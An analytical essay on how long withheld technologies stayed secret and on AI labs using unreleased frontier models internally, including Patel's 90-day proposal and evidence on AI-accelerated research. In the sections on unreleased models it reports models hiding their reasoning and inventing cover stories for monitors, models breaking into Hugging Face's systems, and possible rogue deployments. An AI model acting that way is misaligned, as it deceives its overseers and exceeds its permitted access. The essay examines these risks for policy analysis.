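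France was falling to the German army by then, so few physicists still doubted that the danger was real. Breit had also removed one of Joliot's objections by arranging for authors to eventually get credit for their papers under the original dates. The journal *Physical Review* did not publish the discovery of plutonium until months after the bombing of Nagasaki, as karvind notes in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*. Physicists started this censorship without government help, but it probably could not have lasted five years without the war and the official secrecy that came with it.

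### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. After Hiroshima everyone knew that such a bomb worked, so the United States could withhold only the details of how to build one and the fissile material.

Spies gave the Soviet Union many details of the American atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in June 1945, before its first test. The first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one that destroyed Nagasaki, according to the Lyncean Group. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Even with the stolen information, it still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium.

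American intelligence badly overestimated how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 document reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date when a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months later. A CIA history of the episode records that analysts issued the same forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

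The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test in 1949, but air samples revealed it. Burr describes how President Truman learned on 9 September of abnormal radioactivity in the air over the northern Pacific. An AI lab has no comparable way to detect a model that a rival has trained and kept to itself.

### The NSA's stolen hacking tools

For years the NSA collected software flaws for spying without telling the companies that could have fixed them. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. The most notorious tool exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, hackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files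 on hundreds of thousands of computers, many of which had not received the fix. The US government later linked the hackers to North Korea.

The leak intensified an existing debate about whether governments should stockpile flaws. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) connects that debate with RAND's study. Herr and colleagues found that other people had already discovered one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the product's maker had fixed it. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, about a quarter of flaws would become public within five years, so one in five is close to the expected share, though five flaws are too few to prove much. The theft exposed a large part of the NSA's collection at once, whereas rediscovery would have used it up gradually.

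The NSA could at least limit the damage by getting the flaw fixed, whereas a lab cannot repair or recall a stolen model.

### Face search

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built technology for identifying people from photographs and decided not to release it. He thought people could use it in very bad ways. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped.

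Google kept to its decision, but other companies built similar tools. In 2016 a Russian service called FindFace let users search for strangers on a social network. The American start-up Clearview AI gathered billions of photographs from websites and sold face search to the police. In January 2020 The New York Times reported Clearview's claim that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the past year. Face-recognition software had improved by then and people had put far more photographs online, so a small company could build a tool that had once required Google's resources.

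Google therefore continued to withhold face search after it could no longer prevent others from offering it. Its restraint may still have reduced the harm, because Google could have put face search on billions of phones, while Clearview sold mainly to police forces. Several European authorities later fined Clearview, and a legal settlement in 2022 barred it from selling its database to most American companies. Google's restraint had given governments several years to write such rules before the technology spread, but most acted only afterwards.

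### How far AI resembles these cases

| Technology | Length of the hold | What ended it | What the holder gave up | What slowed imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 3½ to 6½ years | Rediscovery | Credit | Few people worked on the problem |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Rediscovery | Credit and some public trust | Few people worked on the problem |
| Fission results, 1939 | Less than a month | Joliot's refusal | Credit | Very little |
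| Fission results, 1940 | About 5 years | The end of the war | Credit, for a time | War and official secrecy |
| Atomic bomb | Just over 4 years | Soviet work, helped by spies | No sales | Scarce materials and huge factories |
| The NSA's Windows flaw | Reportedly over 5 years | Theft | No sales | Official secrecy and a hard search |
| Face search | 5 to 9 years | Less cautious companies | Possible sales | Weaker software and fewer photographs |

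Only Google gave up a product that it could have sold to the public, and it made its money elsewhere. GCHQ and the NSA benefited from secrecy itself because, as Ellis observes, cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. An AI lab could lose tens of millions of dollars a day by holding back its best system, so these long holds by government agencies are weak evidence of how much commercial pressure a lab could withstand. A lab that uses the system to speed up its own research is more like GCHQ, because it too benefits from keeping the system to itself.

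The number of people looking for the same thing probably explains much of the difference in length. Very few researchers outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. Suppose one team would take 16 years on average to repeat a discovery, with the same chance of success every month. If 20 such teams worked independently, the first would succeed in less than ten months on average. Thousands of researchers at several labs now work on frontier AI, and they read the same papers and move between labs. They are far more like the physicists of March 1939, when two groups made the same discovery at almost the same time, than like Ellis and his colleagues.

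An AI lab has an advantage that GCHQ lacked, because a rival needs advanced chips to train its own system. Anyone who understood public-key cryptography could use it at once. Chips are a weaker barrier than plutonium, though, because companies make them in large numbers and sell them to many customers.

Governments could also protect their secrets in ways that a company cannot, by vetting staff, classifying documents and imprisoning people who talked. Fuchs served nine years in prison, but his arrest came after the Soviet test. The NSA had the same powers and still lost its tools. An AI lab with weaker legal protection and more people to trust should not expect to do better just by being careful.

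### Secrets that never came out

Most of these cases are famous because the secrecy failed. They are also examples of different kinds of failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind happens or how many attempts to withhold a technology succeed. An agency that has kept a secret has little reason to reveal it. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally get permission to publish old secrets only when further secrecy would clearly bring no benefit. If nobody else had invented public-key cryptography, GCHQ might still be hiding it.

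The public record on ciphers has gaps. Schneier on Security notes that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had invented public-key cryptography before it heard of it from the British. After Coppersmith revealed what IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis, Shamir challenged him to say that he had not found any stronger attack on DES since then. Coppersmith chose not to answer, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*.

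RAND's study partly avoids this bias because its records include flaws that were still secret. Ablon used a method from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. It counts the time each flaw had already stayed secret without assuming that the secrecy was about to end. By this method, a quarter of the flaws would stay secret for more than nine and a half years. A list of only disclosed flaws would have missed many of these and made secrecy seem to end sooner than it did. But the flaws belonged to a single group, which did not have to tell customers or investors what it was withholding. Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections.

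The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, such as any software flaws in RAND's collection that another government had secretly found. Those who withhold a technology can also believe they are still ahead after others have caught up. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, American analysts who had not heard about it repeated their forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb, according to the National Security Archive.

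## Whether a system used inside the lab is really being held

Google stopped working on face search when it decided not to release it. AI labs rarely stop working on a system they hold back. They usually use it for programming and research, so an unreleased system may already be helping to build the next one.

### The unreleased models of late 2026

In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 150 years. Mills reported that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. People outside the labs received the proofs without getting access to the models.

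Some people in the industry want to make this arrangement permanent. The companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. But Mills's sources also said that these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This concern went beyond theft, as the spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model.

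If a lab mainly fears that criminals would misuse a system, it can use the system internally and still prevent that misuse, provided nobody steals the weights. If it fears what the system might do by itself, the danger begins as soon as staff start using it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were unreleased at the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. If the lab wants to give society time to adapt, using the system for research works against that aim because it makes the next system arrive sooner.

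### Patel's proposal

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on which he interviews AI researchers, thinks labs have their priorities backwards. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues from three premises:

1. A model that is too risky for the public is too risky to build its successor.
2. Use by the public helps a lab find and correct faults in a model.
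3. Labs will gain less and less from releasing their best models, so the gap between internal and public models will widen.

He therefore wants to add an industry-wide condition to Amodei's proposed waiting period. No lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

Patel would let labs build safeguards against hacking and biological weapons before releasing a model. The public version could also refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for their own research while American labs were waiting. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the version with more safeguards, was also available to the public.

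### Misuse and loss of control

Patel supports his first premise by claiming that the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. He argues that if a lab's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data.

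The claim is too strong, because a model that is dangerous for strangers to use need not be hard to control. If a model does exactly what its user asks, a lab could safely give it to vetted researchers but not to the public, which includes some criminals. The lab would have to make the public version resist every trick for getting past its safeguards, a problem that hardly arises with trusted staff. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely for this reason.

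Monitoring is also somewhat easier inside a lab, because staff can put up with false alarms that would drive customers away, and the lab can keep a model off the internet. But an internal model may be able to change the lab's code or its training data, which no customer's model can do. Delaney and Acharya warn that a model with hidden faults, whether from sabotage or ordinary training, could pass subtle biases on to its successors. They would not exempt internal models from government oversight, just as biological laboratories must follow safety rules even if they sell nothing.

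Patel's premise therefore holds when a lab withholds a model because it doubts how the model will behave, but not when it only fears misuse. A lab that cannot control a model in tests has a poor case for letting it work on the next one, whatever it decides about public release. Mills's sources described fears about both behaviour and misuse.

### What public use can reveal

Millions of users will find rare faults that a small group of testers misses. If a model does something dangerous in one session in a million, testers who run 100,000 sessions have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while the public, with 100 million sessions, would see it about 100 times. Fable 5's history supports Patel here, since researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards even though Anthropic and outside groups had tested them at length.

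But 90 days of public use without incident would not show that a model is safe to use for AI research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds Patel convincing overall but doubts this part. Ordinary users do not give a model access to a frontier lab's training systems, so they would not discover how it behaves there. Patel's exception, under which the public version may refuse to do advanced AI research, weakens the test further because users would learn nothing about how the model does research it refuses to do for them.

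Public use can therefore give a lab good reason not to let a model build its successor, but much less reason to let it do so. The lab would still need to test the model under controlled conditions on the kind of work planned for it.

### What a release would cost

A release also gives rivals something to copy. Moonshot AI reportedly needed less than seven weeks to use Fable 5's answers. Patel's rule would give distillers almost 13 weeks before the model's own maker could use it to build anything. A public version that refused to do AI research would stop rivals from using it as a researcher, but they could still train on its answers about programming and mathematics. If the rule applied only to American labs, a Chinese developer could use those answers immediately.

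A lab that has kept a model's weights can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 in June. A lab cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but Patel's rule requires only that people can use the model, so a lab can comply without releasing the weights. But switching a model off does not erase the answers a rival has collected or undo an attack already carried out with it.

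Patel's rule would also have made Anthropic wait much longer before using Mythos Preview to help build a successor. Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, so a 90-day wait from that day would have ended on 25 May. Under the rule, the 90 days would have started only when Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and would have ended on 7 September. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 by then.

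If a hold also ruled out internal use, the lab would lose a week of using the model for AI research for every week it held the model back. The hold would then be much closer to what the public probably imagines, a period in which a powerful system is not yet changing anything. Labs would also have a strong reason to end holds early and release models with unfinished safeguards. A regulator could reduce that danger by setting a minimum standard for safeguards, but then the length of the hold would depend largely on the regulator.

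Patel's rule might slow safety work too. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest when researchers can study a finished system and use its abilities. The rule forbids only building a successor, but researchers who use a model to find safer training methods may also be building one.

### How much AI speeds up the labs' research

The case for or against internal use depends heavily on how much a lab gains from it. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which drew on internal data about released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of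 the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other labs. Results on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that for overall progress to double, researchers must work about ten times as fast. A model's capabilities depend on both computing power and the quality of the methods used to train it. Researchers mainly improve the methods, so doubling overall progress would require them to improve those methods perhaps two to three times as fast. But they also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally,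 labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas then run out sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm this, but the agreement may be a coincidence. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same reasoning would give a speed-up of only about three to five times before the adjustment for easy ideas. Staff surveys are also unreliable. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

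Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

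Both of Google's statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI can contribute a great deal to research without making it faster overall, because the lab might have slowed down without that help. The statements also had different purposes. A safety report has to establish whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, while an executive in an interview has an incentive to make the lab sound successful.

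OpenAI's evidence falls between the two. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI thought its agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but expected overall progress to grow more slowly than the number of experiments or the amount of code. People still chose the research priorities. OpenAI's November follow-up described the agents' performance as still uneven.

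None of these labs has fully automated its research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from an Epoch AI test, which suggest that AI cannot yet do this. But a lab does not need full automation to benefit from a system it is holding back. If Anthropic really is developing twice as fast, a three-month gap between its internal and public models now represents as much progress as a six-month gap did before.

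### Whether the gap will widen

This is part of the reason Patel expects internal models to pull further ahead. He also expects the delay before release to grow. To release a model, a lab has to build classifiers and user interfaces, prepare its cloud partners, deal with legal questions and train the model for tasks such as making slides, which takes effort away from research. Each new model may also provoke public anger if it replaces more workers. If the lab expects superintelligence to earn far more than today's products, it may decide a release is no longer worth the trouble.

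Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. In the passage AdamYedidia quotes, the fund says that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also says that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, but they suggest that Anthropic already devotes far more of its computing power to building AI than to serving customers.

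But customers still pay for that computing power, and Anthropic could not pay its bills for long by selling outdated products. The holds that labs announced in 2026 also lasted only weeks or a few months. Patel's forecast is therefore less convincing for the labs of late 2026 than for a future in which investors would fund a lab that sold very little.

### A longer lead in fewer hands

Using a system internally makes it easier to keep holding it back. A lab that gives up billions of dollars in sales still gets faster research, because its researchers can work with the best model available. If a rival releases something similar, the lab may have an even better system to sell.

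But internal use protects the lab's position without keeping the capability from the public any longer, because it does not delay a rival in matching the held system. In the simple example from earlier, a follower six months behind reaches that system in six months if the leader keeps its usual speed. If internal use doubles the leader's speed, the follower gets there slightly sooner, in about 4.8 months, because it has more to learn from a leader that is further ahead. It would then trail the leader's newest system by about 60% more than before.

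The example also assumes that only the leader speeds up. If its rivals use AI for research equally well, they catch up sooner and the leader gains less.

A lab that widens its lead this way gains power as well as time. It alone can use the best system for hacking, science or AI research, and a few executives decide what the system works on. Releasing the same model later would not remove the whole advantage, because the lab could still run it with more computing power than its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Patel sees public deployment as a way to keep one company from gaining too much power, since customers and competitors would at least have a version of the same model.

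Outsiders also find it harder to judge a system they cannot use. Mowshowitz points out that public models' results show a jump with Mythos but no other clear change in the rate of progress. A broader acceleration appears only when Anthropic's internal models are added. Governments and voters who relied on public models would therefore have missed one of the most important developments of the year.

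They could not rely fully on Anthropic's public reports either. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company might be to its own threshold.

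A lab can allow more scrutiny without releasing a model. Anthropic's proposed measurements would show the public how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Delaney and Acharya propose that CAISI examine models earlier in their development. Outside reviewers can also notice what a lab has overlooked. METR's May review criticised Anthropic for neglecting the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully, and six months later METR concluded that something like this speed-up was probably happening.

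Outsiders can learn from such measures what a hidden system can do, but the company keeps control of it. Restricted access spreads the benefits somewhat further, but the company still chooses who gets the system and can limit how they use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.
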